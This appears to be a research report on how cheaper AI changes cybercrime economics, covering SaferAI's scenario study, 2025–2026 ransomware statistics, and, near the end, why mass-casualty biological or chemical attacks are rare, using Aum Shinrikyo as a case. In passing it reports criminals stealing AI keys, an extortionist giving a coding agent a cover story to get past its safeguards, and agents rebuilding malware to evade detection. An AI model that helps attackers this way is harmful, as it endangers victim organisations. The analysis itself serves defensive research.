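AI itself costs money, but some criminals avoid paying by stealing access from legitimate customers. ShinyHunters affiliates took one victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears under the customer's name.

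### Four effects on the amount of crime

These savings could bring in new attackers, let existing ones make more attempts, raise their chance of success or put larger targets within reach.

The 2025 extortionist looks like a new entrant to cybercrime, since someone with limited skills would previously have struggled to break into 17 organisations. But nobody knows what this person would have done without AI. They might have rented tools and attacked fewer victims, in which case AI increased the number of attacks by someone who would have been a criminal anyway.

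The Russian-speaking criminal with the exchange accounts is a better example of an attacker making more attempts. After finding one method that worked against an AI company, this attacker tried it on about thirty such companies in roughly four days. The work that AI doesn't do limits how many more attacks a crew can make. Suppose an attack takes 40 hours, with 30 spent on technical work and 10 on negotiation and laundering. If AI cuts the technical work by 90 per cent, an attack takes 13 hours and the crew can make about three times as many. Even if the technical work took no time, the crew could make only four times as many.

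A Russian espionage group had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products began to detect it. A criminal who did the same would fail less often. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. An attacker who can handle that much data can do far more damage with one break-in.

Crime figures rarely separate these effects. If the number of victims doubles, there may be twice as many crews, or the same crews may be working faster or failing less often. The distinction matters for prevention because blocking unskilled users from a model would do little about experienced crews that use AI to save time.

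### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In a December 2025 study published by the research organisation SaferAI, Murray and colleagues try to estimate the effects separately. They model nine kinds of attack, labelled with RAND's OC levels.

| Level | Attack | Victim | Expected harm with October 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Small or medium-sized firm | Rises most |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with bought passwords | Small or medium-sized organisation with valuable data | Rises |
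| OC2 | Phishing to obtain access for resale | Small or medium-sized firm | Rises |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small or medium-sized firm | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large company | Falls |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Regional electricity company | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage | Major electricity company | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Weapons manufacturer | Falls |

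For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the yearly harm attackers would cause without useful AI. For ransomware against smaller firms, they assumed 10 crews making 200 attempts each, a 6.4 per cent chance of success and about $800,000 of damage per success. That comes to roughly $102 million a year.

The researchers then asked how each of these numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks from two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the small-firm ransomware scenario. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. This process was too slow and expensive to repeat for every scenario, so for the rest the researchers used five simulated experts. These were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5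 told to answer as different specialists, such as a malware analyst or a network defence specialist. One human expert checked the simulated answers for implausible values.

The researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the experts' answers. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies the values. Many thousands of repetitions produce a spread of possible losses, which shows how uncertain the total is.

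The study's "state of the art" dates from October 2025, when the best scores it used were 55 per cent on Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Newer models have since overtaken the ones that achieved those scores. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws. The study also estimates harm for a hypothetical AI that can complete every task in both tests. That estimate is probably the better guide to late 2026, at least for criminals who can access the best models. Anthropic's September 2026 report found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models.

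With October 2025 AI, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The decreases in the other two may not be real. In the simulated experts' estimates, current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but those estimates also had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The baseline included a small chance of very high values, and removing it lowered the average even where the best guess hardly changed.

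Phishing and data theft with bought passwords had the largest increases in the total number of attacks. The chance of success rose in every scenario except data theft and espionage. No single factor contributed most in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker did not contribute most in any. The simulated experts expected attackers to hold back because they feared detection or lacked infrastructure.

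The small-firm ransomware scenario shows how new entrants compare with busier crews. These are the simulated experts' most likely values, and the last column multiplies the other two:

| | Crews | Attempts per crew per year | Total attempts per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| October 2025 AI | about 12 | about 215 | about 2,600 |
| AI that completes every task | about 18 | about 250 | about 4,400 |

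Because the factors multiply, Murray and colleagues use logarithms to calculate how much each contributes to the growth in attempts. A factor that rises by 44 per cent counts twice as much as one that rises by 20 per cent, because two successive rises of 20 per cent make 44 per cent. By that method, additional crews account for about 70 per cent of the growth at both levels of AI. However, the uncertainty is much larger than the change. With October 2025 AI, the simulated experts' range was about 4 to 58 crews.

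The human experts expected far more growth than the simulated experts did, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm could differ more than tenfold. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 percentage points on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of crews were up to 70 per cent lower. Simulated experts also produced the figures for the other eight scenarios, so those may be too low as well.

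The human experts also disagreed most among themselves about quantities, and the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of criminals has no obvious ceiling. The experts also disagreed about what keeps people out of ransomware. Some argued that the main barrier isn't technical, because a would-be affiliate has to be accepted by an operator. LockBit, for example, asked applicants for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could manage without an operator by reusing old ransomware code, particularly in countries where the law is weak. The reply was that victims take a threat seriously only if they have heard of the gang. A third suggestion was that existing crews might move into this kind of attack, which would increase the number of attackers in the scenario but not the total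 number of criminals.

The experts agreed that AI could save crews a lot of time, because finding flaws and writing code to exploit them takes longest. They were less sure that each crew would want to make many more attacks and risk attracting attention. They also disagreed about how much AI would help with negotiation. Some expected it to help criminals find more damaging material in the stolen files and write more persuasively, especially if they speak little English. Others doubted that a system's skill at coding was good evidence of its skill at bargaining.

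The study was weakest on larger targets. The number of crews attacking small firms rose, but the number attacking large companies hardly changed. For electricity companies, the number of attackers grew more for the larger target, while the number of successful attacks grew more for the smaller one. The researchers concluded that this effect needed more direct modelling. Their method also struggles with attacks that nobody currently attempts, because any percentage increase on zero is zero.

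The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get round an AI developer's safeguards, both of which would tend to make the estimates too high. Neither test measures skill at deceiving people, even though phishing showed the biggest increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The experts' reasons are more useful because they show which facts are needed to settle the disagreement, such as how many people apply to become ransomware affiliates and how many are rejected.

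### Which attackers gain most

If AI mainly helps beginners, the number of attackers could grow greatly, because there are far more beginners than experts. Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated attacks. Its cases include individuals who sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have required several skilled people a year earlier.

Hughes and colleagues found almost the opposite on criminal forums, where beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts were easier to use. People who could already program benefited more, mostly by using AI to check for errors and look things up. Novices also learn cybercrime from other people, and they value the friendships and sense of belonging, which a chatbot doesn't replace, as much as the information.

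The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic selected exceptional cases while Hughes and colleagues studied ordinary forum users. The Anthropic report also covers several more months, during which the tools improved. "Low-skilled" is also a loose description. The 2025 extortionist directed a coding agent for a month and gave it a convincing cover story, which many forum beginners might not have the patience or ability to do.

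The data on banned accounts don't clearly support either side. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution and the likely harm. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8 per cent of its variation. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 to 56 per cent between the two halves of the year, without the attackers needing to become more skilled. Better detection may explain some of the rise. Claude graded users' skill from their prompts, and a user whose prompts look expert may have had help from another model.

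Some of SaferAI's experts expected the weaker organised crews to gain most, because the best ones already have the skills that AI provides. The weaker crews could still account for less of the extra crime, because a small number of strong crews probably carry out most attacks. The top eight access brokers post about 80 per cent of all listings, and the experts thought activity was probably just as concentrated among ransomware affiliates. Suppose 10 strong crews make 800 attacks a year and 90 weaker crews make 200 between them. Doubling the weaker crews' output would add 20 per cent to the total, while increasing the strong crews' output by half would add 40 per cent.

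Garg and Dev, writing in 2024 for the computing association USENIX, expect both more criminals and a more concentrated market. They distinguish gangs, which have a central leader and specialise in a few crimes, from mobs, which have several leaders and a wider range of business. They argue that long supply chains are unreliable. If each specialist has a 10 per cent chance of failing, a chain of four works 66 per cent of the time and a chain of two works 81 per cent. An organisation that uses AI to do more of the work in-house can therefore sell a more reliable product. They expect customers to choose the most reliable supplier and weaker suppliers to close or join stronger ones, until a few mobs supply everybody else.

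So far there is little evidence for this concentration. The argument assumes that criminals need other criminals to supply their AI tools, but Hughes and colleagues found that they mostly use mainstream commercial products. Anyone can also download software for running automated attacks. Ransomware groups have recently been splitting up. Murray and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68 after police disrupted LockBit. That was a result of policing, so it doesn't disprove a longer-term trend towards concentration. Criminals already buy stolen access to AI models from each other, so if large suppliers emerge, they may be the brokers who resell it.

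### Business models and technology

RUSI doubts an assumption behind most of these predictions, that criminals will adopt a better tool once it exists. Ransomware grew rapidly in the late 2010s, but many of its technical components had by then been common in banking malware for nearly a decade. According to RUSI, the important changes were in how criminals ran the business. They formed organisations instead of working as individuals, divided the work among specialists, directed attacks by hand so that they could tailor their demands, and built recognisable brands.

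But RUSI's list of causes includes cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easier to collect. The history therefore supports the narrower claim that a new tool changes cybercrime when it solves the problem that is limiting profits.

Some recent evidence fits RUSI's expectation of gradual change. Leaked messages from the ransomware group Black Basta show members discussing ChatGPT for phishing, fixing software and checking stolen email addresses. In the JADEPUFFER attacks, a person still directed the choice of targets, built the infrastructure and supervised each stage, although news reports presented the attacks as ransomware run by AI. Hughes and colleagues similarly conclude that AI is intensifying the existing trade in criminal services without overturning it.

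The ShinyHunters cases fit less well with the idea that criminals stick with what works, because these attackers already had a profitable method and still handed much of the labour to AI. RUSI could fairly point out that they kept their business model of stealing data and demanding money for it. But a crew can attack three times as many victims with the same business model if AI saves time on the steps that limit how many it can attack. RUSI's argument is therefore stronger against predictions of entirely new kinds of crime than against predictions of more crime.

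It also applies better to established groups than to newcomers, who have no proven method to give up, and it depends on ransomware staying profitable. Payments fell in 2025, and some criminals are already looking for other income. In March 2026 a dark-web market called Leak Bazaar opened to sell data from ransomware attacks. It lets criminals profit from victims who refuse to pay, and gives them a reason to use AI on the files they have been storing for years.

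## Whether cheaper AI has produced more cybercrime

Extortion groups claimed far more victims in 2026 than in 2025, while criminals were handing more of their work to AI agents. Under the break-even model, cheaper attacks should produce a rise like this. AI probably caused part of it, but nobody can yet say how much, because police operations, newly discovered software flaws and victims' refusal to pay can also raise the number of claimed victims.

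### Record victim numbers

The security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims named on extortion groups' leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). Two other organizations that monitor leak sites reached similar totals. The consultancy GuidePoint Security counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), and the research site Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

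Check Point found 117 active ransomware groups in the third quarter, up from 91 in the second, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71 per cent in the first quarter to 58 per cent in the second and 49 per cent in the third. Multiplying these shares by the total number of victims gives a rough count of victims for large and small groups. The earlier figures come from Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) and Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025*.

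| Quarter | Victims listed | Share of the ten largest groups | Victims of the ten largest | Victims of all other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,592 | 56% | about 890 | about 700 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2,122 | 71% | about 1,510 | about 620 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2,830 | 49% | about 1,390 | about 1,440 |

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, all the growth came from groups outside the top ten, whose victims more than doubled, as one would expect if AI had made it easier to enter the business. However, using the first quarter as the baseline favors that explanation, because the market had just consolidated around a few large groups. Compared with a year earlier, the ten largest groups also grew by more than half.

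Over that year, the number of groups rose by 38 per cent and the number of victims per group by 29 per cent. Additional groups account for about 55 per cent of the growth by the logarithmic method that Murray and colleagues use. With GuidePoint's figures, which show groups rising from 76 to 112, the share is closer to 70 per cent. That matches SaferAI's small-firm ransomware scenario, but perhaps only by coincidence, since a name on a leak site isn't the same as a crew.

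The size of the rise depends heavily on the starting point. Groups listed 78 per cent more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, but only 24 per cent more than in the first quarter of 2025, when they listed 2,289. Some of those earlier claims may have been fake. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2025* notes that groups such as FunkSec had used fake and low-quality claims to inflate their reputations, and that such claims fell noticeably when those groups disappeared.

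### Ransom revenue and fraud losses

Ransom revenue has not grown with the number of victims. Chainalysis traced $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, 8 per cent less than for 2024, although claimed attacks rose by 50 per cent. It expects the total to pass $900 million as it identifies more payments, which would make revenue roughly flat. That would still be somewhat below the totals for 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Ransom payments reported by American financial institutions to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, peaked at $1.1 billion in 2023, according to Orrick's *FinCEN reports ransomware payments exceeded $2.1B from 2022 to 2024* (2025).

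If attacks rose by half in 2025 while revenue stayed flat, the average attack brought in a third less. Profit-driven attackers normally cut back when returns fall that far, unless their costs have fallen too. The rise in attacks is therefore some of the better indirect evidence that they have become cheaper, though criminals may instead have been slow to notice the lower returns, or may have attacked more often to make up for lost income.

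Returns fell because fewer victims paid. Chainalysis's measure of the share who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025. The payment rate recorded by Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) puts the rate at 15 per cent where criminals had only stolen data. The rates rose slightly in the third quarter but stayed near their lows, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). In GuidePoint's negotiations, the share of clients who paid fell over a year from half (of 18 clients) to about a fifth (of 29).

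Estimates of the share of organisations that pay ransoms vary with who is asked. In Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, a survey of IT and security staff by a company that protects login systems, 59 per cent of organisations had paid. Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* gives 54 per cent. Both figures are more than double the rates that Coveware and GuidePoint see among their clients. The downward trend is more consistent across sources, as Semperis' figure also fell, from 78 per cent in 2024.

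Victims have good reason to refuse to pay when a criminal can only promise to delete stolen files. A 2026 leak of the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their breaches secret. The type of data stolen also affects whether victims pay. GuidePoint estimates that ShinyHunters collected about $600,000 per victim in 2026, often for customers' personal data, but it has confirmed no payments from a recent Cl0p campaign that stole mostly engineering files from about 71 companies.

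The amounts victims pay vary too much from quarter to quarter to show a trend. Among Coveware's clients, the median payment fell from about $300,000 to $150,000 and then rose to $400,000 during the first three quarters of 2026. The average was $1.9 million in the second quarter and $1.0 million in the third. A few law firms raised the second-quarter average by paying the Silent Ransom Group, whose members phoned staff while posing as technicians and sometimes walked into the offices. Some of the year's most lucrative extortion therefore depended on skilled human work that AI had done little to replace.

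Cheaper attacks should also make smaller victims worth attacking, but Coveware's cases don't yet show this. The median victim had 750 employees in the second quarter, 50 per cent more than in the first, and companies with over 10,000 employees also made up a larger share of cases. However, these victims all hired a professional negotiator, whereas a ten-person firm might just accept losing its files. GuidePoint expects more attacks on small and obscure organisations.

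Cheaper AI might increase fraud more than ransomware, but official loss figures are a poor test of this. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, a third more than in 2023, while complaints fell slightly to about 860,000. The average loss per complaint therefore rose, which a simple increase in attempts would not explain. The figures also predate the spread of AI agents among criminals.

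### The surge in October 2026

Security companies then had an unusually busy October, which some of them call "Black October". The news agency Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and many put the rise in breaches at between 30 and 100 per cent. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the survey, and the individual answers vary a good deal:

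| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint | Calls from regular customers for response teams | Not stated | Five times as many |
| Sygnia | Attacks | October 2025 | Three times as many |
| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Three times as many |
| Cisco | Incidents | 2026 average | More than double |
| Kroll | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 72% |
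| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a similar period | Up about two-thirds |
| LevelBlue | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 41%, but severe incidents level |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents | October 2025 | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |

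Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, says the survey found that breaches had doubled, the top of the commonly reported range, but notes that not every firm agrees. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents. Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at Rapid7, described a year-long climb but was wary of the idea that criminals using AI were overwhelming defenders.

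The largest increases are in calls and requests for help, which can rise much faster than breaches. Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June. Victims turned away by one company will call another, so if each had to call three companies instead of one, requests would triple even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Some callers had not been attacked. In the third week of October, researchers using AI found long-hidden flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and European governments took sites offline. Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes customers rushing to check whether they were exposed, and a security team spending days on hundreds of supposed attack tools, many of which didn't work. AI caused much of that work through the discovery of flaws, not necessarily through crime.

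Sabin also reports that ransomware gangs had just returned from their usual summer lull, so October would look busier than the summer even in an ordinary year. Comparing with October 2025 avoids that problem, and most of the firms that did so still reported a rise.

Individual investigations also seem to have become larger. Palo Alto Networks told Sabin that cases one consultant could once handle now need teams of five to 20 people. This would explain how Sophos could bill 23 per cent more hours for the same number of incidents. It also means a shortage of investigators is weak evidence about the number of attacks.

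### When negotiation becomes the limit

One of the companies that contacted Sygnia on 29 October was an American firm that a ransomware gang had broken into. Guy Segal, Sygnia's chief executive, told Reuters that the firm agreed to pay, but the criminals replied: "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently."

When a gang that wants money delays a victim who has already agreed to pay, the most likely reason is that it has more victims than its staff can deal with, as Cl0p did in the MOVEit campaign. If AI makes break-ins easy, a gang's income will be limited by how many negotiations and payments its staff can handle.

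Suppose a gang breaks into 10 companies a month and has enough staff to negotiate with 20. If AI raises the number of break-ins to 40, the gang can still negotiate with only 20 victims, twice as many as before. If break-ins rise to 80, its income hardly changes, although it can choose richer victims from a longer list. The elasticity depends on what a researcher counts. It would be high for break-ins and close to zero for ransoms once the negotiators were fully occupied. The elasticity of damage would be in between, because victims who never hear from a negotiator still have to investigate the breach and repair their systems.

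An attack on PaperCut print-management servers shows how much faster breaking into organisations could become than extorting money from them. According to research that GuidePoint cites, one actor used hundreds of AI agents and compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries. If negotiating with each one and collecting the money took 10 hours, one extortionist would need about two years of full-time work.

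GuidePoint concludes that "risk models that assume attacker effort is a limiting factor should be revisited". That is reasonable advice for estimating how often criminals break in, but effort still seems to limit how many break-ins they can turn into money. Rapid7 saw a sharp rise in lower-level intrusions but not in severe incidents, which is consistent with this.

The evidence for a shortage of negotiators is weak. Segal's story concerns one gang, which may have been badly organised. The shortage may also be temporary, because a gang could have a language model negotiate or charge every victim a fixed price. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* describes leaked chats from The Gentlemen, one of the three largest groups, whose core team of about nine people ran a global operation with AI-assisted tools. The team also relied on a wider network of affiliates, so the chats don't show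 how many people the whole business needs.

### Other explanations for the rise

Groups often take victims off their leak sites once they pay. If groups listed every victim who refused and nobody else, the count would be:

**victims listed = attacks × (1 − share of victims who pay)**

A fall in the payment rate from 50 to 21 per cent, which GuidePoint saw among its clients, would raise the number of listings by 58 per cent even if the number of attacks stayed the same. That would explain most of the 75 per cent rise in listings that GuidePoint recorded over the year, but its sample of clients is small and leans towards severe cases. A fall from 28 per cent in 2025 (Chainalysis) to 23 per cent in mid-2026 (Check Point) would raise listings by only 7 per cent. The falling payment rate therefore probably accounts for only a small part of the latest increase. Its effect is much larger over longer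 periods, since the fall from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 28 per cent in 2025 would by itself have more than tripled the number of listings.

Groups also choose when to post listings, which may be long after the attack. One group, DeadLock, listed most of its victims in one batch in July 2026, and these seem to have been older cases.

Police action can increase the number of groups without increasing the number of criminals. Many of the affiliates who left LockBit after the 2024 police operation seem to have stayed with rivals even after LockBit relaunched. Check Point reported record fragmentation in the third quarter of 2025, after several takedowns and the disappearance of large groups such as RansomHub. The top ten groups' share then rose to 71 per cent before falling to 49 per cent. AI tools improved throughout that period, so they can't fully explain a share that moved in both directions.

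Attackers who belong to no known group, whom Coveware calls lone wolves, accounted for 17 per cent of its cases in the second quarter of 2026 and 6 per cent in the third. Their share should have risen if AI were freeing individuals from the need for a gang. The figures don't support that simple claim, but one quarter's data from one company can't settle the matter.

Attacks also come in bursts when criminals find a useful flaw. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) attributes record attack volumes in July and August 2025 to one vulnerability that the Akira group exploited. EconoTimes' *Beazley Finds Ransomware Cases Rose 38% as Exposed Services Were Targeted* (2026) reports that the security company Beazley handled about 38 per cent more ransomware cases in the third quarter of 2026. Among cases where Beazley could identify how the attackers got in, the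 share that involved exploiting internet-facing services rose to 28 per cent, from 14 per cent the quarter before. If the other cases followed the same pattern and the 38 per cent is also a comparison with the previous quarter, exploited services account for about two-thirds of the increase.

Attackers may have used AI to find new flaws, so a burst of them doesn't rule out AI as the cause. But if AI-discovered flaws had been driving ransomware for some time, exploited vulnerabilities should have become a more common way for attackers to get in. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* found that their share of incidents fell 14 percentage points to 18 per cent, so any such effect must be recent.

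Almost all these figures come from companies that sell security products or services and profit from alarm, which is a reason for caution. But that incentive doesn't explain why Sophos and Huntress, which share it, reported flat numbers. The claims of overload are also more credible than a sales forecast, because turning customers away costs a company money.

*The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026* (Connolly, 2026), written for the security software company Emsisoft, is more sceptical about AI. Connolly suspects that AI developers' announcements about dangerous models are partly self-promotion. Iran and Russia recently attacked data centres with physical weapons, and Connolly suggests that they might have used AI-assisted hacking instead if it worked well. This is weak evidence about criminals, because a government at war may want to destroy a building, whereas an extortionist needs the victim's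 business to survive long enough to pay.

### What an "AI-linked" attack means

In October 2026 CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reported a figure from the Semperis survey. CBS describes the 84 per cent as the share of surveyed victims who experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI, whereas Semperis describes it as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". The two shares can differ if some victims suffered several attacks, and 69 per cent of respondents said criminals had targeted them more than once in the past year.

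"In some way" is very broad. It could cover an AI agent that ran the whole break-in as well as a criminal who asked a chatbot to correct the spelling in a ransom note. A much lower share in the same survey, 40 per cent of respondents, said they had been victims of an "AI-based" ransomware attack, which sounds like a narrower category. That figure may be lower partly because it is a share of all respondents, including any who were not attacked. Proofpoint asked a different question and found that 65 per cent of ransomware victims thought AI had made the attack more effective.

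Victims also can seldom tell what software an attacker used, because they see only an email, a stolen password or a locked computer. They may assume that AI wrote a message because it is fluent.

Even a perfect count of AI use would not show how many attacks AI had caused. Suppose criminals used AI in 84 of 100 attacks, and one in ten of those 84 would not have happened without it. AI would then have raised the total from about 92 attacks to 100, an increase of 9 per cent. If half of the 84 would not have happened without AI, the increase would be 72 per cent, and the survey is compatible with either figure.

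### Data that would measure the elasticity

To estimate the supply elasticity, a researcher would need data on both attempted attacks and their full cost. Leak sites and incident responders give only a rough idea of the number of attempts, and nothing in their figures reveals the cost. Suppose that attacks rose by 50 per cent. The implied elasticity depends on how far the cost fell and how much of the rise the lower cost caused:

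| Fall in full cost | Elasticity if cheaper attacks caused the whole rise | Elasticity if they caused half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The same surge could therefore mean that criminals respond very strongly to cost or hardly at all. The lower values are still above the illustrative 0.1 used earlier for mass-casualty attacks, but they would not justify a model in which crime rises sharply whenever tools get cheaper.

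Insurers could help count attacks. They receive claims both from victims who pay ransoms and from those who refuse, and they know how many policies they have sold. A monthly rate of claims per thousand policies, adjusted for changes in customers' security, would avoid the main bias in leak-site counts. It would still miss failed attacks, which researchers could estimate from decoy systems that record break-in attempts.

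Information about costs would have to come from the criminals. Leaked chats from groups such as The Gentlemen and the Silent Ransom Group may show how many hours members spend on each victim and how they divide the proceeds. If several leaks covered the months before and after a group adopted AI, researchers could estimate how much labour AI saved.

Researchers would also need to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period. They could compare attacks that AI makes much cheaper with attacks that it barely affects. Suppose AI halves the cost of one kind of attack and leaves the cost of another unchanged. If the first rises by 80 per cent and the second by 20 per cent, shared causes such as weaker policing could explain a 20 per cent rise in both. The first kind would still have grown by a factor of 1.5 relative to the second, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6.

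Comparing countries by language might also help. If AI has increased phishing, the increase should be largest in countries whose languages few foreign criminals speak well, because translation used to be a larger obstacle there. A strategist at the Japanese telecoms company NTT told Reuters that attacks in Japan "have been skyrocketing", which fits the prediction but isn't a measurement. Researchers could also compare cybercrime before and after sudden changes in access to AI, such as when a developer blocks a common method of misuse or releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

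These comparisons would overstate the effect on total crime if attackers switched between kinds of attack. In the example with an elasticity of 0.6, some of the growth in the cheaper attack may have come from criminals who would otherwise have committed the other kind. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual attackers as they changed methods and brands, perhaps by tracing the cryptocurrency wallets they reuse.

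## Why few people attempt mass-casualty biological or chemical attacks

Terrorists turn to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons so rarely that researchers can record every publicly known case. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, has recorded 593 for the 35 years to 2024, including unsuccessful plots, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder 2025). By comparison, extortion groups named 2,830 victims in a single quarter of 2026.

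Few people attempt mass-casualty biological or chemical attacks, partly because the weapons are hard to make and partly because most violent people never want one. To attempt a biological attack, someone has to want to kill a great many people, accept that the dead may include their own side, prefer an unfamiliar weapon to guns or explosives, and then start the work. Each condition rules out most of the people who meet the earlier ones.

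### Four filters on intent

Few people want to kill anybody. The United States has 5 to 8 homicides a year per 100,000 people, and Righetti points out that far fewer people want to kill hundreds of thousands of strangers. Most terrorists don't want that either. They often want publicity for a cause, which is much easier to get with a bombing or an assassination than with a biological or chemical attack.

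Torres (2016) complained in *Who would destroy the world?* that researchers who study threats to human survival had hardly discussed who would carry out an attack on that scale if they had the means. Torres later described three kinds of belief that could motivate one. Some apocalyptic believers think the world must be destroyed before it can be saved. Misanthropes may simply hate humanity, or think that ending life would end suffering. Some radical environmentalists want industrial society to collapse or the population to shrink. Torres gives 15 case studies, but Righetti considers only about three of them close to what a pandemic attacker would be like.

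Even people who want mass death may reject a contagious weapon, because the disease could spread to the people they claim to be fighting for. Covid-19 showed how far an outbreak can travel. Gary Ackerman, Zachary Kallenborn and Philipp Bleek considered the pandemic's effect on extremists in *Going Viral*, an article in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. They thought it might encourage apocalyptic groups but discourage groups with narrower goals, as *Pandemic Raises Spectre of Bioterror* (2024) reports. Overall, they judged that the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much", according to *From the Editor* in the same journal. Concern about harming their own side is weaker among people who act alone, since they have fewer allies to protect. Torres found online communities whose members discussed using pathogens and accepted that bystanders would die.

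Terrorists also tend to stay with weapons they know. Ackerman and Pinson found that lone attackers usually choose simpler plots. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 11 attacks because of its scale and complexity. They went ahead anyway, which shows that terrorists can be persuaded to try an unprecedented method. Some attackers may also want a new weapon because it would shock people more.

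Would-be attackers often go back to familiar weapons. Of 32 CBRN plots in START's records that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 led to a conventional plot. In Sydney in 2017, a cell directed by the Islamic State (ISIS) planned a chemical attack, switched to putting a bomb on an aircraft, failed, and went back to the chemical plan before police stopped the cell. These plotters had no interest in profit, but they still switched weapons according to what seemed feasible while keeping the aim of killing.

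Finally, an attack requires someone to begin working on it. Righetti distinguishes a person who tells a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, a person who would press a button to cause one, and a person who takes real steps towards it. Only the third counts towards the radicalization rate, the share of people who begin a serious effort at a given kind of mass-casualty attack in a given year. Righetti counts an effort as serious if it involves at least one month of sustained work.

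### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo got past all four filters. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed imprisoned members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises what the team learned.

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Shoko Asahara. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that his followers could help to avert. He later taught that the apocalypse was inevitable and only they would survive it, and eventually that they should bring it about. The turning point seems to have been Japan's 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

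By then its leaders had secretly disposed of the body of a follower who drowned by accident in 1988, murdered a member who wanted to leave, and murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek argues that each crime made the next easier and made it harder for anyone involved to leave. Even so, only about a dozen people carried out the attacks, in a sect that had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Others helped, probably often without knowing what they were helping with.

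Aum had more money and staff than almost any terrorist group. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction, from a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor.

Asahara chose biological weapons soon after the election defeat. The sect released biological material several times between 1990 and 1993 and apparently harmed nobody. It was developing chemical weapons at the same time, and came to rely on them as the biological work kept failing. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Danzig's team concluded that chemical weapons are the more viable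 option for terrorists, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

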